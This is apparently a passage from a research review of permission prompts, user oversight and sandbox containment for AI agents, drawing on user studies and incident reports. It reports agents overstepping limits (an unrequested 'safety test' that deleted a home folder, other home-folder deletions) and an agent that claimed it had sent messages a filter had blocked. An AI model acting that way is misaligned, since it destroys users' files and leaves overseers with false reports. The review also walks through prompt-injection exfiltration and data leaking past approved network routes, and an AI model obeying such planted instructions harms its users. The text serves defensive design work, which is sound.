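Yan tested a situation much closer to the office worker's. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of its tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

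Yan compared three ways of making the decisions:

| Design | Who decided | Prompts per person | Time spent | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The user | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model review | A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | Rules set beforehand, with the user deciding wherever a rule was "ask" | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

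The model in the second design could allow an action or send it to the user, but it could not block one. It sent ten actions to users, including all seven cases of overreach, and users approved those seven 46 percent of the time. The 53.9 percent is therefore another measure of human judgment and provides little evidence about a reviewer like auto mode. If Yan had let the model block everything it sent to users, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed: binning a promotional email, booking the ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

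Rules that people wrote themselves performed surprisingly poorly. The 35 participants in that group each set one rule for spending money, one for sending or publishing, one for deleting and one for reading private information. Of these 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so most of these people had recreated the permission prompts.

The participants who could set "never" and "allow" rules faced 245 cases of overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants decided the other 199 themselves and approved 133, or 67 percent, compared with 40 percent among people who reviewed every action individually. Some of that difference comes from selection, because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. Selection can't explain the group's overall block rate of 39.6 percent, though, because that figure includes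 the cases blocked by "never" rules.

Yan's data can't show why people approved so much. They may have felt that the system was already protecting them because they had set up rules. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked least. Their earlier intentions also predicted their approvals poorly. Before the task, participants said what the assistant should do in a set of examples. When an "ask" rule later brought up an action matching an example they had answered "never" to, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

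A "never" rule on private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach without hindering any of the assigned tasks, since none required such information. Only ten of the 35 people chose that rule. But they couldn't have known in advance that the tasks wouldn't require private information, and a prudent person might keep the choice open with a new assistant. Yan suggests warning people, before they choose "ask", how many decisions it will leave to them.

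The gap between people's own rules and approval of each action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the gap between people's own rules and model review did not. After the first round, Yan recruited more people for the rules group only, which weakens the random assignment. The gap was, if anything, larger in the original sample.

More importantly, approving overreach may not be a mistake. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, while only seven let it announce the trip publicly. Somebody who accepts $12 of travel insurance they never requested may have decided it was a good idea. Yan measured whether people held the assistant to its original task, which is a stricter standard than preventing harm. No real money or messages were involved, so the participants had as little to lose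 as Anthropic's testers.

Even so, people without technical backgrounds in Yan's experiment refused 60 percent of the overreaching actions when they judged every action, while participants in Anthropic's experiment refused 14 percent of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants read plain sentences about money and messages, answered 18 prompts rather than 50 or more, and had good reason to refuse seven of them. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

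### What a better prompt can do

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, changed only the permission prompt. In one of their scenarios, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then requests permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a permission prompt that describes only this last step gives the user no reason to object.

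Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
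| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last prompt showed the user's restriction at the top and, just above the buttons, a plain statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Each part of that statement was linked to the log entry that supported it. The prompt didn't label the request as forbidden, so the volunteer still had to judge whether it was.

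Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers the facts, rather than from organising them better. The log and the last prompt contained the same information, so comparing them shows the effect of organisation alone. After adjustment, the better-organised version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have helped considerably or not at all. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

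Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Even a short command can hide its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Prompts that show changes directly seem to work better. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, or access to secrets, without close review.

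The more detailed prompts would be impractical in everyday use, though. Half the requests in the experiment were malicious, so volunteers who read carefully often found something to refuse. If an office worker received 50 harmless prompts a day and handled them as these volunteers did, they would spend about 28 minutes on them and wrongly refuse seven. Most people would soon stop reading. Detailed prompts are practical only if something else has already dealt with most of the requests.

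The facts in the last prompt were meant to come from a monitor that tracks where each file's contents originated. That monitor can sometimes handle the harmful request as well. In a separate test without human participants, Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions itself. The number of runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 52 of 120 to 6 of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. If software can establish that a file breaks the user's instruction, it usually makes more sense to block the file than to explain the problem to the user and rely on them to reject it.

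### Supervising agents that use a computer

Clearer evidence can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. A new display listed what each task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the supporting steps. People found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 73 percent with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

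The source of the evidence may explain part of this, since a plain summary is useful only if the user has good reason to believe it. The new display followed the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick beside that requirement. Hossain and colleagues designed their prompt around records that never relied on the agent's account.

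A study of deceptive websites is more encouraging about live supervision. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes and costs that appear late. People supervising an agent avoided ten of the 16 more often than people browsing alone, did equally well on four and worse on two. Harmful default settings were avoided by 33 percent of people browsing alone and 80 percent of those supervising an agent. The samples were small, so the individual figures are uncertain.

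Participants often succeeded by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, without working out the trick. This judgment is useful and requires no technical knowledge. The drawback was that several people looked only at the product the agent had chosen and never saw the alternatives. Participants also accepted most of what the agent did between interruptions, but they almost always checked when it explicitly asked them to confirm something, such as placing an order.

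### When designers can rely on user judgment

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the user reads it and then judges it correctly. Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the user reads with attention, and *u* the share of those that they judge correctly. The user catches *a* × *u* of them. Someone who reads half and understands half of what they read catches a quarter. If an agent makes *n* harmful requests and each would do damage *d*, the expected damage is

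*n* × (1 − *a* × *u*) × *d*

Designers can raise *a* by asking rarely and giving users time to decide. They can raise *u* by asking about the user's own wishes and stating the consequence plainly. They can reduce *d* by limiting the harm a wrong answer can do. These are the five conditions for relying on the user, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**The question is rare.** The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment supports this condition, as does the attention that Tang and colleagues' participants gave to an occasional request for confirmation. But the starting figure was already low, so rarity isn't enough. The mix of questions probably matters too, because a user who has to find one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones learns to expect harmless ones. A sandbox improves the mix and the number by removing routine prompts.

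Rejected plans, the reasons developers give for stepping in and Yan's 60 percent figure all suggest that users are better at judging questions about their own wishes than technical ones, though no experiment has compared the two while keeping everything else equal. People also change their minds, so a designer who relies on users for questions about their wishes has to accept some answers that contradict what the same user said an hour earlier. It would be odd to count all of those as failures.

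**The prompt states the consequence plainly.** This condition has the most direct experimental support, because Hossain and colleagues varied little besides the prompt. It isn't sufficient either. Yan's descriptions were very plain, yet people who judged every action still approved 40 percent of those that overreached.

**Having time to decide** plausibly helps users catch harmful actions, but this is mostly untested, and none of these experiments varied the time available. Volunteers spent twice as long on Hossain and colleagues' best prompt as on the shortest one, but they also had more to read. Eight of Tang and colleagues' participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". A prompt that waits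 for an answer allows time to think, though a deadline can take that time away.

**A wrong answer does bounded harm.** Experiments on attention can't test this requirement, but their results show why it is necessary. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had every reason to expect trouble, yet even with the best prompt tested they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. No design in these studies brings *a* × *u* close enough to 1 for the user to be the only protection against a serious loss. People may well pay less attention once they know that the damage is limited, as some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees did. That is reasonable as long as they are right about the limit.

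Suppose that once a month the invoice agent asks the worker whether to pay €4,200 to the firm's printing company. The worker knows whether the firm owes the money and has until the afternoon to answer. But the worker can't tell from the company's name whether the account number came from the firm's records or from a forged PDF, so software has to check that before the prompt appears. Someone also has to set a payment limit low enough for the firm to survive a mistaken approval.

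## How containment should scale with expertise

The firm's owner might reasonably have a higher payment limit than a new clerk, and a programmer might want fewer limits on shell commands than either. Anthropic's rule of matching isolation to the user's capacity for oversight works only if experts catch far more harmful actions than other people do, and if designers can tell who the experts are. The evidence that experts catch far more is mixed, and products have few good ways to identify them.

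### Whether experts catch more

The best evidence that skill helps comes from the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study in which 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks in Python. In two of the six, the researchers had planted a defect in the agent's code that the supplied checks did not catch. One program was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total would not have been zero.

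Beginners fixed the hidden defect in 2 of 12 tasks (16.7 percent), intermediate programmers in 18 of 46 (39.1 percent) and advanced programmers in 8 of 14 (57.1 percent). The trend is probably not pure chance, but the groups had only 6, 23 and 7 members, so the real gap between beginners and advanced programmers could be much smaller or larger than 40 points. Participants rated their own proficiency, and nobody tested it.

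Participants fixed the easiest defect 75 percent of the time and the hardest 8 percent of the time, a wider gap than the one between skill levels. A person's general skill level is therefore a poor guide to whether they will catch a particular problem.

People who often gave multistep work to an AI were not measurably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did. The number of sessions a user has completed is therefore a poor basis for relaxing the limits.

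Participants did more than run the compulsory checks on the agent's work in 65 of the 71 tasks that had a hidden defect and a usable result. But they looked into a risk raised by the task's requirements in only 40, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects that they found by other means. The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, came when they had to decide what to look for, which is where knowledge of programming would plausibly help most.

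These participants had a finished program they could run as often as they liked. They spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and about six on tasks where they didn't. Someone answering a permission prompt sees one line of code and usually spends seconds on it. Fixing a defect also requires programming skill that refusing a command doesn't. The experiment therefore shows that skill helps people evaluate code, but it is weaker evidence about permission prompts.

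*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found no such advantage when an attacker had manipulated the agent. The researchers gave each of 303 participants three of nine realistic tasks. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé swayed the agent's choice of job candidate. In another, a poisoned source led the agent to recommend a malicious software package. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

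Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent answered "yes" or "unsure", which Li and colleagues count as perceiving the attack. Their lower figure, 2.7 percent, includes only those who also correctly described how the attack worked. The higher figure matters more for safety, since a user can stop an agent without knowing exactly what is wrong, but it would also include someone with a vague doubt about something else.

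People with advanced technical expertise noticed the attack 6.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.6 percent for everyone else. In the task with the malicious package, none of the technical professionals noticed anything, while 8.1 percent of the others did. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts concentrated on the quality of the agent's output and trusted the process that produced it. But they report no significance test for these gaps and give inconsistent sizes for the groups that saw different warnings. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise didn't help people notice the attack than that it made them less likely to.

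The two studies are compatible because the experts had the relevant knowledge in the first case but not in the second, even though both involved software. A programmer who understands refunds can find a missing subtraction by reading the code. But knowing Python isn't enough to tell that a stranger has tampered with a package, or that a résumé contains hidden text.

Warnings helped more when the result was easy to check. An alert that interrupted users whenever the agent's output was suspicious raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3 to 40 percent in the cover-letter task, but only from 7.9 to 15 percent in the travel task, where the agent had inflated one company's price. Users could check the letter by rereading it, but they would have had to look up the price somewhere else.

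Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve about twice as often as new users but interrupt more, which may be a sensible use of limited attention on long tasks. Interrupting offers little protection against a deletion that finishes in two seconds, though, and Anthropic expects it to work less well as people start running several agents at once. Nobody has published how many harmful actions these interruptions stop.

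### Developers who lost their files

In July 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI investor and startup founder, reported that an agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder, which holds a user's documents and settings. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a high-autonomy mode of Codex. During a cleanup task, a helper agent got the location of the home folder wrong and ran a command that erased it. Shumer stopped the process, but it had already done much of the damage.

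OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company's Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running Codex with neither the sandbox nor the automated reviewer. The model tried to change the setting that records the home folder's location in order to create a temporary folder, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. No prompt appears in that mode, so users had no chance to apply their expertise.

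In August, developer Sebastien Guillemot lost an entire data folder and a week's work, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He had wanted a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) explained that Claude had started a safety review nobody had asked for. It noticed that a symbolic link could lead the script to delete files outside the temporary folder, so it wrote a "safe" version that was supposed to refuse to delete them. To prove that this version worked, Claude tried to delete the home folder, and the safeguard failed.

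Claude was checking for a real danger, and a good programmer might have praised the review. But a deletion safeguard should be tested in a sandbox that contains only worthless files. A boundary around the temporary folder would have made the same test harmless.

Other stories of this kind are less reliable. The report of 48,000 files deleted in under two minutes rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. Together, these cases show that an agent can make a critical decision without the expert's involvement, but they can't show how often experts lose files, because developers use these agents most and are quick to write about the accidents.

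### How other industries divide up their users

Electrical engineers have long had to design the same product for people with very different knowledge. IEC 62368-1, the international safety standard for electronics such as televisions, computers and chargers, sorts people into three groups. A skilled person has the education or experience to recognise hazards and reduce the risk of injury. An instructed person has learned about particular hazards from a skilled person or is supervised by one. Everyone else is an ordinary person.

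The standard also sorts sources of energy into three classes. People may feel a class 1 source, but it doesn't hurt them. A class 2 source can cause pain but not injury, and a class 3 source can injure. The 5 volts in an ordinary USB socket fall into class 1 and household mains into class 3. Each combination of person and energy source then has its own basic requirement:

| | Class 1: no pain | Class 2: pain | Class 3: injury |
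|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | No safeguard | A basic safeguard | Two safeguards, or one reinforced safeguard |
| Instructed person | No safeguard | The person's own precautions | Two safeguards, or one reinforced safeguard |
| Skilled person | No safeguard | The person's skill | The person's skill, with protection against accidental contact |

A basic safeguard, such as the insulation around a wire, protects people in normal use. A second safeguard protects them if the first fails, and a reinforced safeguard does both.

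In this grid, instruction replaces a built-in safeguard only against pain, so an instructed person still gets the same protection from injury as everybody else. By that reasoning, an hour of training would not qualify an office worker to approve an agent's commands that could destroy the firm's records. Even a skilled person needs protection from accidental contact. Somebody repairing one part of a power supply may know that the part beside it is live and still touch it when a screwdriver slips. Skill protects people from dangers they recognise and act on, but not from lapses such as approval fatigue.

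The international standard for laser products, IEC 60825-1, bases safeguards on the hazard and doesn't require the manufacturer to guess the buyer's skill. A product's class depends on how much laser light can reach a person. Class 1 is safe in normal use, while class 4 can blind people, burn skin and start fires. Products in the strongest classes, 3B and 4, must have a removable key and must not emit accessible laser light without it. Employers then decide who gets the key and what training they need.

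A class 1 product can contain a powerful laser if the maker seals it in a housing that cuts the beam when opened. Similarly, a designer can give an agent every shell command and still make it fairly safe for a novice by running it on a copy of the invoice folder in a virtual machine with no network connection.

The comparison between electricity and agents fails in several ways. An engineer can measure a voltage, and it means the same thing in every building, but a deletion command can be harmless or ruinous depending on the folder, and an agent's whole risk class can change when the user connects an email account. Attackers and some capable models also search for ways around containment, a problem that electrical insulation doesn't have.

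People also have reflexes that protect them from physical hazards, but not from mistakes like a wrong file path. For example, the safety of class 2 lasers, which emit low-power visible light, relies on the user blinking or looking away, which takes about a quarter of a second and no thought.

Relying on skill alone is harder to justify for agents than for electrical work. An electrician can usually switch off the power first and chooses each movement, whereas an agent's supervisor approves actions the agent proposes, perhaps dozens of times an hour, and the harm may fall on colleagues or customers. Product law also distinguishes between skilled and ordinary users, but designers need a way to set limits long before a case reaches court.

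### A worked example

Some invented costs can show how much skill would have to improve to replace containment. The expected loss is

harmful actions × share missed × loss per action

Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions in a year, and each would cost the firm $5,000. A user who catches 13.6 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, misses 86.4 percent, so the firm loses 10 × 0.864 × $5,000 = $43,200.

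Now suppose nobody reviews anything, but containment reduces the cost of 95 percent of the harmful actions to $100 each, perhaps for the time spent restoring a file from a copy. The other 5 percent get past containment and cost the full $5,000 each. The average cost per harmful action is 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $5,000 = $345, so the firm loses $3,450 on ten of them.

For a reviewer without containment to do as well, the share missed would have to be $3,450 ÷ $50,000, or 6.9 percent. The reviewer would have to catch 93.1 percent of the harmful actions. More generally, if containment covers a share *c* of harmful actions and reduces the loss from each of these from *D* to *d*, the catch rate needed to match it is

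*c* × (1 − *d* ÷ *D*)

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If containment covers only half of the harmful actions, the firm loses $25,500, and a reviewer who catches 49 percent of them does as well as containment. If containment covers 14 percent, it is about as useful as Anthropic's testers. If each harmful action would cost only $120, because backups already make it easy to repair, the firm would lose $1,037 with the weak reviewer and $1,010 with containment. The $27 difference would hardly pay for setting up a sandbox.

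A user can also review actions inside a boundary. Containment then removes most of the loss from the harmful actions the user misses, so people who miss more benefit more from it. The next table uses the original costs and assumes that the user catches the same share of harmful actions with and without containment. The 57.1 percent is the advanced programmers' success rate on hidden defects, used here for illustration, and the last two rates are invented.

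| Share the user catches | Loss without containment | Loss with containment | Saving from containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | $43,200 | $2,981 | $40,219 |
| 57.1% | $21,450 | $1,480 | $19,970 |
| 90% | $5,000 | $345 | $4,655 |
| 99% | $500 | $35 | $465 |

Containment also blocks useful work, and the last column is the most that work could be worth before the limits cost more than they save. If the limits block $25,000 of work a year, the firm should keep them for the first user and might remove them for the other three. The main argument for giving experts more freedom is that they may both catch more mistakes and lose more work to the limits, since they try more unusual things.

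But the firm can usually make a narrow exception instead of removing the boundary, and this is better even for a quite skilled user. Suppose that all $25,000 of blocked work needs access to one extra folder, and that opening the folder exposes the firm to one of the ten harmful actions. For the second user, the other nine still cost 9 × $345 × 0.429, or about $1,332, and the exposed one costs $2,145 on average. The total of $3,477 is far below the $21,450 the firm would lose with no boundary, and all the work gets done.

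An average loss can look acceptable even when one possible loss would close the firm. In the original example, the 5 percent of actions that escape containment account for $2,500 of the $3,450 average loss. If one action could cost a million dollars instead of $5,000, the firm should care more about it than about the other nine together, however rare it is.

### A rule for scaling

The same arithmetic gives a rule. Let *n* be the number of harmful actions the agent attempts, *r* the share that the user catches, and *W* the value of the work that containment prevents. Containment is worthwhile when

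*n* × (1 − *r*) × *c* × (*D* − *d*) > *W*

Blast radius sets the upper limit on *D*. Reversibility lowers *D*, because if the firm can undo a deletion, it spends a few minutes restoring the files instead of losing them. The user's ability affects the inequality only through *r*, which depends on both the person and the kind of action, not on job title. For the office worker, *r* may be high when the agent sends the summary and low when it runs the `find` command, while the reverse may be true for a programmer.

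Designers can't measure most of these quantities precisely, but they can sort actions roughly, much as the electronics standard sorts energy:

| What the action could do | User who has not shown they can judge it | User who has |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo, such as renaming a file | The agent goes ahead | The agent goes ahead |
| Serious harm, easy to undo, such as deleting a folder with a tested backup | Software confirms the backup, and the user confirms that they want the deletion | The user may allow a batch in advance |
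| Little harm, hard to undo, such as a routine email to a colleague | The user confirms the recipient and the contents | The user may set a standing rule |
| Serious harm, hard to undo, such as sending the whole folder outside the firm | The agent can't do it, and the user may ask someone qualified to allow it | The user may allow it once, with protection against slips |

Everyone starts with the same limits on what the agent can do. A person's expertise then determines which limits they may lift, and for how long. Designers should ask for more proof of expertise when lifting a limit could do more harm in the worst case.

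Scaling containment to what the agent can reach sometimes gives the opposite answer to Anthropic's rule of matching isolation to the user. A novice who tries an agent on a spare laptop with no accounts and no files worth keeping needs very little containment, because there is almost nothing to lose. A senior engineer whose computer can reach the customer database needs a lot. Anthropic is right that the two differ in their capacity for oversight, but what the agent can reach may matter more than the user's expertise.

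OpenAI treats its own staff in much the same way. Its account of how it runs Codex internally lists a configuration that allows read-only mode and the mode that limits changes to approved folders, but not full access. The network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI keeps these limits even though few people are better placed than its own staff to judge what Codex does.

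The argument from autonomy still applies when a machine holds only its owner's work, because *W* should include the value the owner places on freedom.

### Finding out what a user can judge

The easiest way to gauge expertise is to ask users how skilled they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-rated proficiency tracked success, but the skill was familiar and users had no reward for exaggerating. If a higher rating removed annoying limits, people would have a reason to exaggerate.

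Confidence is a much worse guide, and a button marked "I understand the risks" mostly measures confidence. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a hidden defect and rated their confidence, they put it at four or five out of five. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Li and colleagues found the same problem. In their study, 8.0 percent of people with high confidence in their ability to spot AI problems noticed the attacks, compared with 8.9 percent of those with less confidence.

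A product could also judge expertise from the user's record of approving and refusing the agent's actions. Approval rates don't show expertise, and refusals help only if someone later checks which were right. An employer knows more than the software does about what its staff can do, and could have an administrator assign permissions. The administrator would still have to ask which systems each person maintains, because a job title like "developer" doesn't show that.

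Direct tests would be better evidence. The product could occasionally show the user a dangerous request that it would not carry out even if approved, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and record whether the user refuses. But a user would have to pass 42 tests in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 93.1 percent of harmful actions, the rate that matched containment in the example. Each test would interrupt real work, and the product would also need to include harmless requests, because otherwise a user who refused everything would pass.

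Someone who scores well on a test may not stay alert afterwards. In the 36-person study, when a task with a hidden defect immediately followed an obvious failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that people can be alert in one task and relax by the next. If so, a test is poor evidence of how alert an expert will be later in the week, and the expert's permissions should expire.

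Before the `find` command runs, the product can run the same search without the deletion and show the user a list of the files that would be deleted. The office worker could then see, without any technical skill, that the list contains 14 temporary files and no invoices. Designers could instead quiz the user by asking them to pick the files from a set of options, but this is unnecessary because the software would have to run the same search to mark the answer.

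Software can't grade a quiz on an action's consequences if it can't work out those consequences itself. An unfamiliar installation script, for example, might do anything, so nobody knows the right answers in advance. Designers most want to know the user's ability for such actions but can least easily test it, so these actions should stay in a sandbox for nearly everyone.

Tests could still help teach people. Participants in the 36-person study saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though some of the gain may have come from practice. Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated attacks, and over 90 percent of the participants who noticed an attack under the two stronger kinds of warning said they would be more careful in future. But these participants were only stating an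 intention, and they had already done better than the majority, who noticed nothing.

### Novices with expert tools

An accountant who installs a coding agent gets prompts written for programmers, and the agent can also do work well beyond what the accountant knows. One participant in the 36-person study knew what the program should produce but didn't understand all of the code, and accepted it once it passed the tests.

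Approval prompts can push non-experts towards the least safe setting. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that Codex had no sandbox on Windows when he joined the team in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or switch on full access and approve nothing. The prompts were tedious for everyone, but programmers sometimes learned something from them, so users who couldn't understand them had a stronger reason to turn them off.

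The default therefore has to suit the least expert person likely to install the product, who may not discover that the agent has too much access until files are gone. An expert who needs more access can ask for it, which takes a minute. Codex's default now comes close to this standard. OpenAI describes it, for local work, as letting the agent read files, make changes within the project folder and run routine commands there.

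### Modes that unlock more access

OpenAI gives the most permissive setting in Codex a commendably blunt name, "danger-full-access". *Permissions*, a page in the developer manual, says that people should use it only when such broad access is "intentional". But a novice who copies the setting from a web forum also intends to turn it on, so requiring intent doesn't exclude people who don't know what the setting exposes.

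The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that, after the July deletions, OpenAI said they shouldn't happen even without protection, and that it was adding safeguards and directing people towards safer settings. It didn't blame users for choosing the mode. The electronics standard treats skilled people the same way, protecting them from a slip even though they accept a known hazard. Most Linux systems already have a small version of this protection. Their deletion command won't erase the top-level folder, which contains everything on the machine, unless the user adds an option written for that purpose. Expert modes for agents could protect the home folder in the same way, since hardly anyone wants to delete it.

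The bigger problem with full access is that it removes every limit at once. A developer who needs the agent to install one package gives up both the file and network limits, usually for the rest of the session. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes a sandbox whose file and network limits the user controls, which makes smaller exceptions possible. A good exception would cover a single folder or web address and expire when the task ends.

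The switch also has to be out of the agent's reach. If an agent can edit the file that stores its own permissions, an injected instruction can give a novice's installation an expert's permissions. An agent that can only ask the user to change the setting may still argue persuasively that the task can't continue otherwise. In an office, the simplest solution is to have an administrator control the switch, much like the laser's removable key. A worker who wants the agent to install an extension sends a request to the administrator, who lifts that one limit for that job and restores it when the job is finished.

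## What containment costs and what it fails to stop

Even if nobody lifts a limit, a contained agent can do serious harm. It can ruin files it has permission to change, send data out through a route the limits allow, or exploit a flaw in the containment itself. Containment also makes agents slower and less capable, and people who lose patience with the limits may turn them off.

### Damage inside the boundary

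Nick Davidov, who lost the family photos, had asked Cowork to delete temporary Office files while organising the desktop, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. That is almost the same job as in the invoice example. Limiting the agent to the desktop wouldn't have helped, because the photos were among the files he wanted organised. They weren't in the computer's bin, but Apple's support staff told him about a feature that restores an earlier backup, as Landymore reported in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. Davidov now advises people not to let the agent touch anything "hard to repair", which is a good rule for choosing which folder to give it.

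Users are likely to notice a missing folder, but Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found damage that is much harder to spot. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for an edit followed by its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. After ten such pairs (20 edits), the three strongest models had corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average, or roughly 1.4 percent per edit, which few people would catch by skimming. Giving four of the models tools to edit files and run code made the results slightly worse.

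Those models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The tasks also left out anything a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the figures don't apply to jobs like renaming invoices. But a sandbox doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the user asked the agent to change the document. A backup helps only if someone notices the error before newer backups replace the good copy. It would be safer for the agent to work on a copy while ordinary software compares it with the original. If a ledger's total changes during a reorganisation, a bookkeeper can tell without reading any code that something has gone wrong.

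### Data that leaves by an approved route

Days after Cowork launched in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal a user's files through an address on Cowork's approved list, as Willison described in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Cowork can't function without contacting the address, which belonged to Anthropic, so the control on outgoing traffic allowed it. But other customers can also store files there, and the control checked only where the data was going, not whose account would receive it. A hidden instruction in a document could therefore make Cowork send the user's files to the attacker's account.

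*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. Anthropic later wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly" and the data left anyway. The company had thought of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations, but it now treats each address as a "capability grant", or permission for everything anyone can do there. To fix the flaw, it added a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries that session's own token. The checkpoint has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

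Applying this lesson to every approved address would take a lot of work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents under a strict network policy that still allowed 205 domains, a list adapted from Anthropic's default for the web version of Claude Code. Someone would have to know what each of those sites lets a visitor upload, and to whom. Anthropic could fix its own address because it runs the service behind it, but a firm that approves a file-sharing site for one supplier may have no way to block uploads to other people's accounts on that site.

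Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured the conflict between stopping leaks and getting work done. They ran a coding agent on 18 tasks that contained an attack and 12 harmless ones, each twice, under five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Attack runs that did harm (of 36) | Harmless runs completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 12 | 24 |
| A check on each action the agent proposes | 6 | 24 |
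| A sandbox with no network | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with a program outside the sandbox delivering approved requests | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets in outgoing messages | 2 | 24 |

Cutting off the network stopped all the observed harm, but it also stopped every harmless task that needed to send something. Once a program outside the sandbox could deliver requests to approved addresses, all the harmless tasks worked again, but four leaks also got through. The search for secrets stopped some leaks but missed a secret that the agent sent in a slightly different form.

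In a much smaller follow-up, the delivery program accepted only one fixed public message. It blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate reports, because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected way. When Singh and Srinivasa allowed for different line breaks, both reports arrived and both attacks still failed. The whole study used one model and tasks they had written themselves, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. But it suggests that checking a message's contents can work when the message is very predictable. In the invoice job, software could let the summary go only to one named colleague, without attachments, but it would still have to check that the text contained only totals.

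Each time the fixed-message rule blocked a message, the agent reported that it had published the message. An office worker reading that report would probably assume the colleague had received the summary. The software that enforces a limit should therefore tell the user directly when it blocks something.

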